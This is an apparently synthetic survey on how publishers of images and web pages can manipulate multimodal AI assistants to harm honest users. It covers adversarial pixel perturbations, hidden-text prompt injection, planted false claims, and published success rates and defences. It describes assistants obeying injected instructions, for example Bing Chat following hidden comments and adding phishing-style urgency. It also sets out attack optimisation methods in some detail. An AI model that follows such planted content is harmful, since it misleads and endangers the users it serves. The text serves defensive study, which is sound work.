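# Third-party content as an attack on honest users of multimodal AI assistants

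## Content providers, honest users and the assistant between them

In a third-party content attack, the publisher of an image or web page manipulates it so that an AI assistant harms the honest user who asks the assistant to read it. The publisher, or content provider, may have created the material or only altered it, and need not interact with the assistant directly. The honest user asks an ordinary question and does not want the assistant to misbehave. These attacks became possible when chat products began to bring outside content into conversations. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains that a conversation may now include content from many sources, which a third party can use to mislead the model.

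Suppose someone edits a photo of a street and posts it online. The edit changes each colour value by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, too little for a viewer to notice. Another person saves the photo and asks an assistant to describe it, and the assistant replies "Please reset your password".

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, got that answer from OpenFlamingo, an open-source model, for about half of the photos they altered at this strength. They prepared the photos and supplied the prompts themselves, so the experiment did not test how a user would respond to the answer. To lose a password, the user would have to take the answer for a genuine notice and type the password into a page that the attacker controls, so a real attacker would probably want a web address in the answer too. Schlarmann and Hein also produced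 captions with such links, and argued that users would be inclined to follow them because the same model describes unaltered pictures reliably.

### How outside content gets into the answer

OpenFlamingo is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts*, a survey by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), describes three parts of such a model. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A fusion module converts those numbers into a form the language model can use. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt, the picture and the tokens already written.

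The model converts the user's question and the provider's pixels into numbers and uses both in one calculation to produce each word of its answer. Changing the pixels therefore changes the probability of every word in the answer. The attacker looks for a small change that makes the model likely to output a chosen text, called the target sentence.

A picture can also keep affecting answers after the user has stopped thinking about it. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) points out that an uploaded image usually stays in the model's input for the whole conversation. In the paper's scenario, a user finds an attractive landmark photo on social media and asks the assistant where it is. The assistant answers correctly, but much later, when the user asks which stock to buy, it recommends the one the attacker chose.

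Web pages reach the model by a different path. An assistant with search turns the user's question into a query, fetches some of the results, and places their text in the model's input next to the question. A browser assistant does the same with the text of the open page. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, were the first to work out how a hostile publisher could exploit this. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions placed in content that an assistant reads as data but may obey as commands. Their main live target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the current page from a sidebar in the Edge browser. They put instructions in HTML comments, which the browser does not display, and Bing Chat followed them. They used local pages, so the public never saw the instructions.

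Greshake and colleagues traced the weakness to the lack of a clear line between data and instructions. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the same explanation in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which says that generative models combine the data and instruction channels, so whoever controls the data can try to give the model instructions. In one of the 2023 observations, Bing Chat closed the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt into the chat box but complied with such a prompt when it arrived inside a page.

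This problem comes partly from how developers assemble products. *SoK*, an overview of attacks on multimodal models (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), classes indirect prompt injection as a threat to the whole system, because an agent can do harm this way even when its individual components have strong safety properties.

### Four routes

The street photo contains a computed perturbation, a small change to an image's pixels that an algorithm calculates to change the model's output. Researchers limit how much any one pixel value may change, and call this limit the perturbation budget, ε. In the password case, ε was 1/255 of the full range. A perturbation contains no words for a person or a text filter to find. However, computing one directly requires the model's weights, which attackers do not have for most commercial assistants.

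Text-in-image injection needs no such access. The content provider writes an instruction into the picture, as legible text or in a colour that nearly matches the background, and relies on the model to read it. In 2023 and 2024 some models read too poorly for this to work. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, failed to recognise even black words on a white background. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) observes that current models read text in images well but do not necessarily let it override the user's request, and suggests that they may treat such text as data.

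Greshake's group attacked Bing Chat through hidden text on a web page. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists other hiding places in its report on a Google DeepMind study of traps for AI agents, including styling code, image metadata and the tags that screen readers use. The page looks normal to the reader, but the assistant also receives the hidden text.

The simplest attack is a false statement. For example, a page gives a wrong number for a bank's helpline, and the assistant finds the page and passes the number on. The page hides nothing and contains no instructions, so a detector that looks for commands will find nothing. The user is worse off even though the assistant summarised its source correctly. The DeepMind study similarly distinguishes instructions buried in a page from emotional or authoritative-sounding content that influences an agent's reasoning.

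Real pages can mix these. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who controls only the content about its own product. The seller adds general instructions to promote the product, and the assistant supplies personal reasons based on what it legitimately knows about the user. Every fact in the resulting recommendation may be true, but this is still an attack in the sense used here, because the assistant is working towards the seller's goal while the user believes it is working towards the user's own goal.

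### Three harms

A misleading answer misrepresents what the user asked about. Zhang and colleagues altered a stock chart so that LLaVA discussed the real chart but interpreted it optimistically or pessimistically, as the attacker preferred. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to summarize search results incorrectly. Such answers are hard for a user to catch because they are on topic and may be mostly right.

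Redirection sends the user somewhere harmful. In one demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, Bing Chat told the user that they had won a gift card and had to verify an account to claim it. The injected text had asked for persuasion without specifying how, and the model added the urgency of a limited-time offer on its own. *VisInject* (2026), a study of image attacks, notes that product design makes redirection easier because an address in the reply becomes a clickable link inside an interface that the user trusts. OpenAI, writing about the design of agents, describes the general pattern as a source, which is a way to influence the system, joined to a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. In the password case, the user is the one who follows the link.

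In a false-claim attack, the attacker wants the assistant to repeat a particular false statement, whatever the user asked. One example is the second target sentence in the 2023 OpenFlamingo experiments, which reported that a person had suffered severe side effects after vaccination. The harm may spread beyond the user, who can pass the claim on in good faith.

Indirect prompt injection has other uses too. NIST lists attacks that steal private data or make a service unusable, and Chen and colleagues concentrate on attacks that disclose private data or use the assistant's tools without authorisation. These attacks share the routes described above, and results about them help show whether an assistant obeys outside content, but not whether a user would believe a manipulated answer.

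### How this differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who tries to make the model produce what its developer forbids. Much of the early research on image attacks dealt with jailbreaks. Of the 14 attack papers that Liu and colleagues list, ten treat the user as the attacker, three treat a third party as the attacker, and one covers both. Most of a defender's options depend on whether the attacker is the user or a third party.

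| | Jailbreak | Third-party content attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The user | The content provider |
| Who bears the harm? | Usually other people, or the developer | The honest user |
| Who knows the prompt? | The attacker, who writes it | The user; the attacker has to guess |
| Must the change go unnoticed? | No | Usually, both in the content and in the answer |
| Does refusal training help? | Yes, this is its purpose | Little, if the target sentence is harmless in itself |
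| Does banning accounts help? | Yes, once the developer spots the abuse | Hardly; the account belongs to the victim |
| How many people can one item reach? | One conversation at a time, unless the user shares the method | Potentially everyone whose assistant takes it in |

Some of these differences make the third party's job harder. A jailbreaker chooses both the image and the accompanying text, and can make them work together. A content provider controls only the image, which has to compete with the user's real request, such as reading a total off a receipt. Chen and colleagues include this competition in their threat model and criticise earlier studies for leaving the user's prompt empty or generic. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows only that the question will concern the image.

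An attacker who targets honest users must also avoid being noticed, whereas a jailbreaker can upload a square of coloured noise and accept an unrelated reply. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried third-party attacks through images and sounds in 2023, but they put no limit on the size of the perturbation. Schlarmann and Hein objected that users would notice, so they kept to budgets of 1/255 and 4/255. The assistant's answer must seem plausible too. If it describes a street as "Please reset your password", a careful user might dismiss it. The later work on stock charts and delayed recommendations is largely an attempt to make such answers less odd.

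The remaining differences favour the attacker. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for forbidden content such as weapons instructions or abuse. A password-reset reminder or a stock tip is not forbidden. Whether it does harm depends on who planted it and why, which the model can't tell from the words alone. Liu and colleagues classify wrong answers without harmful content as a problem of robustness, which they treat as separate from safety. Refusal training still helps somewhat when the attacker wants abusive output.

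Developers can train models to resist planted instructions. During training, Anthropic exposes its Claude models to instructions embedded in simulated web content and rewards them for recognising and not following those instructions. This can work well. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios in 2026. But this training teaches models to recognise instructions, and a plain false statement contains none, nor does a computed perturbation in any readable form.

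NIST lists banning accounts as one response to attacks by users. This mostly fails against a content provider, because the account in the logs belongs to an innocent customer asking about a picture. But an attacker may test versions of an image on the live service before publishing one, as the threat model of Chen and colleagues allows, and those tests could expose the attacker. The attacker in *VisInject* never queries the deployed model.

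Greshake and colleagues wrote of "potentially affecting millions of benign users", and the seller's text in the study by Wang and colleagues can be reused unchanged across customers. So far these are statements about what one item could do. The number of people affected depends on how many assistants fetch the page or receive the image, and on whether the attack works on the models behind them. An image tuned to one open model may have no effect on someone who uses another.

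### Access, transfer and success rates

Whether an attack carries over depends first on what the attacker could see while preparing it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and says researchers study such attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. For models with downloadable weights, however, this worst case is normal because anyone can get the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's answers, or in the strictest versions not even those. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows part of the system. Schlarmann and Hein tested a gray-box attack in 2026 by trying images built on an open model against fine-tuned versions of it.

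An attack transfers if it was built on one model, or for one prompt, and also works on another. Attackers without access to a commercial model's weights would like to compute a perturbation on an open model and use it against the commercial one. Image classifiers, which only choose a label from a fixed list, are often vulnerable to this. Chen and colleagues did not see comparable transfer when the goal was to make a vision-language model produce a specific text. A white-box result is therefore good evidence about the model attacked but weak evidence about a commercial assistant. Transfer between prompts matters more here than in a jailbreak, because the honest user will phrase the question in their own way.

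The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack met the attacker's stated goal. That goal differs between studies, so their rates are not directly comparable. In the 2023 OpenFlamingo experiments, an attack succeeded when the output contained the exact target sentence. In the stricter 2026 follow-up, Schlarmann and Hein require the planted recommendation to appear when the user raises the chosen topic and to be absent from every earlier turn. Wang and colleagues count the cases in which the user accepts the promoted product, although their users are language models.

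The measured success rate depends just as much on whether attempts or environments are counted. VentureBeat reports that tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 used 129 web environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Anthropic published both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one did. If exactly one of the ten attempts had succeeded in every environment, the first figure would be 10% and the second 100%.

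## The theory of how small image changes control an answer

Because a vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time, the probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If x is the picture, z is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the sentence, then

p(y | x, z) = p(y₁ | x, z) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, z) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x, z)

An attacker who wants the assistant to write "Please reset your password" wants this product to be large for that one sentence. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and put a minus sign in front. The result is the negative log-likelihood. It is zero when the model is certain to write the sentence and grows as the sentence becomes less likely. Schlarmann and Hein set up their attack on OpenFlamingo as a search for the perturbation δ that makes this quantity as small as possible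 for a target sentence t:

minimise − log p(t₁ | x + δ, z) − log p(t₂ | t₁, x + δ, z) − … − log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁, x + δ, z)

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The attacker calculates each term as if the model had already written the earlier target words, so the attacker can score every position at once. Training uses much the same arithmetic to adjust the model's weights so that good answers become more likely, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

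Attackers usually solve this problem with projected gradient descent. For every pixel value, the attacker calculates which direction makes the target sentence more likely, then moves the value a small step that way. If a value has moved further than ε from the original, the attacker sets it back to the limit, which is the "projection". The attacker then repeats the process on the new image. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes this as the standard attack for testing defences.

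Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated attack and defence as one problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the model's error most, and the developer looks for weights that keep that maximum error low. On small image classifiers, they started the attacker's search from 100,000 random points around the same picture and found that the runs ended at very similar error levels. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

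A failed search does not prove that a picture is safe, especially if the search was short. When Schlarmann and Hein allowed changes of 1/255, a ten-step search never produced the target sentence, but a 5,000-step search produced it for 83 of 100 photos.

### Why tiny changes add up

Many image encoders take 150,528 inputs, three colour values for each pixel of a 224 × 224 picture. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and that a higher total makes the target sentence more likely. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.01. The attacker may change each input by 1/255.

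The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change increases the score, for a total increase of 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this multiplies the odds by about 365, so a sentence that started at odds of one to a thousand ends at better than one to three.

Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, which is why ordinary camera noise does not make an assistant ask for a password reset. The typical combined effect of these random changes is √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015.

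In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a linear argument that the combined effect of small pixel changes grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. They also tested whether random noise could replace computed perturbations in training. A classifier of handwritten digits trained on noisy pictures still got 86% to 90% of the attacked digits wrong, about as many as with no special training. Training on computed perturbations reduced the error to about 18%.

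The figure of 5.9 depends on the invented weights. If their average size were 0.001, the shift would be only 0.59. Real networks are also not weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks behave linearly close to a given picture, and found that they were less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to small changes, and reviews rival explanations, including that classifiers rely on patterns that help to tell categories apart but are easy to disturb.

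The OpenFlamingo results are also evidence against a purely linear account. If the score were linear, a single step to the limit would be the best possible attack, but a single step never worked in the OpenFlamingo tests. The toy score therefore explains how invisible changes can have a large effect, but it can't be used to predict how often an attack on a real assistant will succeed.

### Long sentences and repeated attempts

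Longer target sentences are harder to force because the probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the attacker gets each of ten tokens to a probability of 0.99, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.90. At 0.9 per token, it falls to 0.35. For a sentence of 25 tokens, the same per-token probabilities give 0.78 and 0.07. Schlarmann and Hein accordingly called their eight-word vaccination claim "much more challenging" than the four-word password message.

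These figures apply when the model draws each token at random according to its probability. Some systems always pick the most likely token instead. They produce a ten-token sentence every time if each token has a probability of 0.6, even though those probabilities multiply to only 0.006.

How exact the answer has to be depends on the harm. An attack that makes the assistant output a web address fails if one letter is wrong, so *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) counted such attacks as successful only if the output matched the target exactly. An attacker who wants to promote a stock has more freedom, because hundreds of different sentences would work.

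The content provider can also choose which picture to publish. If the attack works on one picture in ten, the chance that twenty attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the chance of at least one success is 88%. If it works on one picture in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is only 18%, and the attacker would need about 230 attempts to raise it to 90%.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If a model resists a particular target sentence whatever the picture, the pictures will tend to fail together and more attempts will add little. The attacker also needs to find out which picture works, which is easy with an open model on their own computer but harder with a commercial service, where the tests leave a trace. If the attacker publishes all twenty pictures untested and each user opens one, the attack still works on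 only one in ten users. A low average success rate is therefore weak reassurance when attackers can test their pictures, though it is more reassuring when they can't.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula contains the prompt z and the model's weights, and a content provider usually knows neither. It also assumes that the model receives exactly the picture the attacker computed.

Bailey and colleagues handled the unknown prompt by summing the loss over many prompts. They built each image using 52,000 ordinary instructions and tested it on 1,000 others. This can work, but the same small changes must produce the target output after all of those prompts. Their attack on LLaVA needed larger perturbations than the 1/255 that was often enough for OpenFlamingo with a known prompt. The models and success criteria also differed, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

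They tried the same approach for the unknown model, adding up the loss over two open models and testing the picture on a third. It worked on the first two but never on the third, although the loss there fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this loss is an average per token, as is usual, a loss of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 5% for each token, which is far too low to produce a whole sentence. Attacks on commercial models face the same difficulty when the attacker wants an exact text.

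Processing can damage a perturbation before the image reaches the model. Websites often recompress uploaded pictures, and assistants resize them to fit the encoder. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so an increase in one can cancel a decrease in the next. JPEG compression discards the kind of fine detail that makes up a small perturbation. When Bailey and colleagues added random noise, pictures with larger perturbations withstood this better. The pictures that best withstood both noise and compression contained a large visible patch, which a user would probably notice. None of these pictures had been designed to survive such processing. The team expects that an attacker could account for it when computing the perturbation, though the same small pixel changes would then have to meet more conditions.

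### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes a classifier's label for a given picture. An experiment can show only that certain searches for such a perturbation failed, while the proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, including adaptive ones. The proof does not cover larger changes or establish that the label is correct.

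Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the best-known method for large networks. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds strong random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small perturbation barely shifts this cloud of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the winning label has a probability of at least p₁ and every other label has at most p₂, the result cannot change within the radius

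R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. In practice the system estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than with certainty.

The radius measures the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The smallest change to a whole picture moves all 150,528 inputs by 1/255 and has a length of about 1.5. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, for 37% of pictures at a radius of 1 and for 19% at a radius of 2. The guarantee therefore covered that smallest change for between 19% and 37% of pictures. The noise also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures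 to 57% at these settings.

Smoothing is particularly hard to apply to per-pixel limits. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a wide class of noise, the largest ε that smoothing can certify shrinks as the number of inputs grows. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) converts the radius to a per-pixel limit by dividing it by the square root of the number of inputs. A radius of 1 then covers about two thirds of one step in a pixel's value. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, which allows a larger radius and offsets some of the loss.

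Free text causes a more basic problem, because smoothing relies on a vote among a short list of options. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that if every possible answer counted as its own class, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and answers of twenty tokens would give about 10⁹⁰ classes. The noisy copies of a street photo would produce many differently worded descriptions, and none would win a majority.

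The solution is to have a second language model sort the answers into groups, such as harmful and harmless, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The guarantee provably holds despite some sorting errors when there are two groups and the error rate is below one half. Processing a hundred noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre processors, and processing a thousand took 38 seconds. The certified radius with a hundred copies was about 60% of the radius with a thousand.

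The choice of groups matters greatly for third-party attacks. A sorter that looks for harmful language would put an honest stock tip and a planted one in the same group, so an attack could replace one with the other and the certificate would still hold. Grouping by meaning is closer to what an honest user needs. It works best for questions with one short answer, such as the total on a receipt, and less well for "describe this photo", where noise may change what the model mentions.

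*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that the encoder's description of an attacked picture stays similar to its description of the original. The guarantee does not cover the answer that the language model then writes. At the stronger noise setting, the average certified radius was 0.36 to 0.51, depending on the encoder. Two of the three encoders withstood actual attacks several times larger than that, so an attack just outside the certified radius will not necessarily work.

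*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that covers changes to the picture and the text together. It shows that separate guarantees for each can't simply be combined, because two changes that are harmless alone may flip the decision together. But the joint guarantee applies to a safety filter that answers "safe" or "unsafe", takes about 500 seconds per example to compute, and ensures almost nothing once the attacker can add five tokens. Instructions hidden in web pages are usually longer than that. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certifying the whole chain from picture to written answer remains difficult.

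### Instructions and data in one input

Planted instructions require no pixel calculations and have a separate theory. Greshake and colleagues attributed these attacks to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) later turned this explanation into a formal argument.

The theory starts from the requirement that decisions such as refusing a request or calling a tool may depend on what outside text means, but must not depend on irrelevant details of how it is encoded. According to the theory, training alone cannot guarantee this, for three reasons. First, the model converts a word into the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, so the source of a single word can't be identified from its numbers. Second, the model can't use outside text without mixing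 it into the calculation that produces its decisions. Third, the same content can be encoded in endless ways, and training covers only a finite number of them.

The last step of the proof does not follow. The proof shows that training cannot guarantee the same decision, but then concludes that the decision will differ. A model may well behave correctly on encodings it never saw in training. Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two small open models, and both models refused all five, although the wording of their replies changed. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee from training, but it can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed, and it is consistent with a very low rate.

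Pant and colleagues also exempt systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, block outside text from influencing certain decisions, or leave permission for tool use to a program outside the model. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a form could run as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how developers solved this by setting the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. Ordinary language has no comparable grammar that developers can set in advance, and they train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

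Even a perfect separation would leave much of the third-party problem unsolved. The requirement covers refusals, tool use, routing and memory, but not whether an answer is true, so a page with a false helpline number does not violate it. Separation also would not stop a computed perturbation, because when a user asks what a photo shows, the answer is supposed to depend on the pixels, which the attacker controls.

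## Experiments on open models with full access to their weights

A successful white-box experiment shows that some ordinary-looking pictures make an open model give the answer an attacker chose, but not whether an attacker could find such pictures for a closed commercial assistant.

### One sentence from one photo

In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, a model that is now outdated. It had 9 billion parameters and combined a small language model with CLIP, an encoder that learned to match pictures with captions. The test photos came from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday scenes. The main test was "zero-shot", meaning the model saw no example photos with captions first. The prompt was little more than the photo and the word "Output". The attack used 500 search steps per photo.

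| Target sentence | Success with changes up to 1/255 | Success with changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.66% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4% | 83.8% |

The rates at 1/255 partly reflect limited compute. In the test on 100 photos, the rate for the password message was 12% after 100 steps, 56% after 500, 69% after 1,000 and 83% after 5,000. Schlarmann and Hein stopped at 500 steps in the main test because they lacked the compute for more, and they expected longer searches to raise the rate for the vaccination sentence too.

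The researchers also gave the model four example photos with captions before the test photo. When they altered only the test photo, the rates at 1/255 barely changed, to 53.2% for the password message and 4.3% for the vaccination claim. When they altered the examples as well, the rates rose to 86% and 23.2%. A stranger rarely controls everything in a conversation, but a user who uploads several pictures from the same website comes close to giving a stranger that control.

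An untargeted attack, in which the attacker only wants the answer to be wrong, is much easier than making the model give a chosen caption. Schlarmann and Hein measured the damage with CIDEr, a score that counts the phrases a caption shares with human captions and gives more weight to unusual ones. The model scored 84.01 on unaltered photos, 9.59 after changes of up to 1/255 and 1.69 after changes of up to 4/255. The last score is lower than that of human captions assigned to the wrong photos at random, which score about 3. The model's accuracy on OK-VQA, a test of questions about pictures, fell from 34.72% to 1.92% after changes of up to 1/255.

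In one example, the model described a photo of elephants as "A kitten peeking through a...". Most users would notice the error, but a blind user who relies on the assistant to describe the picture would not. Schlarmann and Hein mention blind users, along with newsrooms that might generate text from images automatically.

### The same attack on newer models

OpenFlamingo received the same prompt during the search and the test, so the 2023 results don't show what happens when a user words the question differently. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tested this on Qwen3-VL, a much newer open model. They made 469 pairs of photos and tried to make the model see the main object of one photo in the other, for example a cat in a photo of a dog. They counted that attack as successful only if the model named the cat as the main object, confirmed that a cat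 was present and denied that a dog was. They asked each question in a new conversation.

A 2023-style attack, which pushes the model towards a chosen answer, met all three conditions for about 24% of pairs at 4/255. Raising the budget to 16/255 hardly helped. The attack worked well on the question it was built for, but when asked for a one-sentence description, the model usually did not describe the cat as the main object, and it often still reported the dog.

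Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar then targeted the encoder's output to the language model instead of the answer. Without using any particular question, they altered the dog photo until the numbers for each region resembled those for the same region of the cat photo. This method met all three conditions for 38.2% of pairs at 4/255 and for 72% at 16/255. The result for Qwen2.5-VL, an older open model, was a similar 33% at 4/255. Researchers who had tried only the 2023 method could have mistaken its plateau for robustness.

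Videos were easier to attack. With changes of at most one step per colour value, the attack fully replaced the subject in 35.9% of 128 video pairs. However, the researchers altered only the frames the model would sample, so a different sampling rate would have included unaltered frames. They did not test whether the alterations survive re-encoding, which video platforms do routinely. A language model graded all the answers, and the researchers did not compare its grades with human ones.

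Many of the failures would still mislead someone. At 4/255, the model confirmed the false object in a further 42.4% of photo pairs but failed one of the other questions. It also merged the two pictures into one plausible scene. In one case it described the cat from the target photo lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog photo. A user who checked the description against the picture would find the steps in the right place, which may make the cat harder to question than a wholly unrelated caption. (With a dog in plain view, though, most people who look will still notice.)

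### From one answer to the whole conversation

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes dialogue poisoning, an attack meant to influence what an assistant says after its first answer. The researchers altered a picture so that the model's first reply contained an instruction, worded as if the assistant had decided on it by itself. Chat models receive their own earlier replies as input at every turn, so the instruction was still in the input when the user asked the next question, and the model followed it.

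In their examples, LLaVA talked like a pirate while still answering questions about the picture. PandaGPT, a model that also accepts sound, kept mentioning Italy after the user gave it an altered audio clip. Another clip made it output a phishing message.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues present these attacks as proofs of concept and give no success rates. The user can read the planted instruction in the first reply. The researchers had first tried two simpler methods. One was to add the instruction to the picture as text, or to the audio as speech, but this had no effect on these models. The other was to look for a picture that the encoder would turn into the same numbers as a written sentence. They found none, because the encoders for pictures and for text produce such different numbers.

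Bailey and colleagues measured this kind of control on a version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model. They built one picture for each goal and budget, so their rates are percentages of user requests, whereas Schlarmann and Hein reported percentages of photos. A rate of 94% means that a single picture worked for almost every request, but it doesn't show how many other pictures would have worked as well.

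| Largest pixel change | Outputs an exact text with a web address | Copies the user's message into an email command | Answers as if a false fact were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The false fact was that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome. Planting it was much harder than planting a fixed text, because the output the attacker wants depends on the question. When the attack worked, the model also inferred related falsehoods, such as that the Tiber is the river beside the tower. The 5% success rate at 8/255 represents one answer out of only 20 test questions. Most of the successes came from pictures that no longer closely resembled the original photo, so an attacker who wants to plant a consistent falsehood by this method has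 to accept visible changes.

The figure in the email column falls from 80% to 73% as the budget grows from 4/255 to 8/255. A larger budget can't make the best possible attack weaker, since every picture allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The search found a less effective picture at the larger budget. Differences of this size between two budgets, or between two models, may therefore come from the search.

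An attacker may control only part of what the model sees, such as an advertisement in a screenshot of a web page. Bailey and colleagues simulated this with a square patch whose pixels they could choose freely. In a fixed position, a patch of 60 × 60 pixels, about 7% of the picture, made the model produce the exact text the attacker wanted for 95% of requests, while a patch of 40 × 40 never did. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half of the picture to reach 98%. The attack is therefore much harder for an advertiser who doesn't know where the advertisement will appear on the user's screen.

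Researchers are still trying to make one picture work with many questions. The white-box attack in *Attention Hijacking* (2026) is explicitly designed to produce the same target response whatever the user asks about the picture.

### Changed answers and chosen answers

Optimising every picture separately is slow. Bailey and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours on a data-centre processor for each picture that had to make the model produce an exact text. An attacker who wanted to alter thousands of photos would prefer to do the slow optimisation once and reuse the result. *VisInject* tested a method of this kind at 16/255. The researchers first computed an artificial image that pushed several open models towards a target phrase. A ready-made network then turned that image into faint noise, which they added to ordinary photos.

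Each of the 6,615 pairs compared had one answer to the original photo and one to the altered photo. The noise changed the answer in 66.4% of pairs. Only 50 pairs (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and only two contained the phrase itself. Counting every changed answer as a success would therefore greatly overstate how often the attack conveyed the attacker's message.

The 66.4% average also combines models with very different results. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs, and its answers never changed, although the researchers had used that model to build the attack. The other three models' answers changed at least 99% of the time. The few deliveries mostly involved screenshots and documents, where a web address or an account number would not look unusual.

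These low rates are compatible with the high ones from Bailey and colleagues, who optimised each picture directly for its target. In *VisInject*, the network that spread the attack to new photos partly erased the target phrase. *VisInject* is mildly reassuring for defenders worried about attackers mass-producing such pictures with little effort, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who spends hours on one popular picture.

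### Slanted answers that stay on topic

The self-interpreting images that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, such as the altered stock chart, change the slant of an answer but not its subject. The researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each of 15 photos, with answers that had the desired slant. They computed the perturbation from 40% of these questions and answers and tested it on the rest. Because the perturbation had to fit many different answers, it could not simply make the model produce one fixed text.

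The experiments covered twelve goals on three open models, with changes to the photos of up to 32/255. The table gives the share of answers that met the goal, first for the original photos and then for the altered ones.

| Goal | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18% → 44% | 13% → 41% | 11% → 43% |
| Negative tone | 16% → 33% | 3% → 5% | 26% → 18% |
| Republican slant | 0% → 45% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 27% |
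| Democratic slant | 0% → 38% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 37% |
| Investment spam | 0% → 51% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 49% |
| Attacker's web address | 0% → 22% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 31% |

A model may well sound cheerful about a holiday photo without any attack, so the results need to be compared with the rates without one. By that comparison, the attack made a positive tone more common on all three models. When the goal was a negative tone, it had almost no effect on LLaVA and backfired on InstructBLIP. Some of the other goals, such as answering in English, were nearly always met without an attack, so success on them is not evidence that the attack works.

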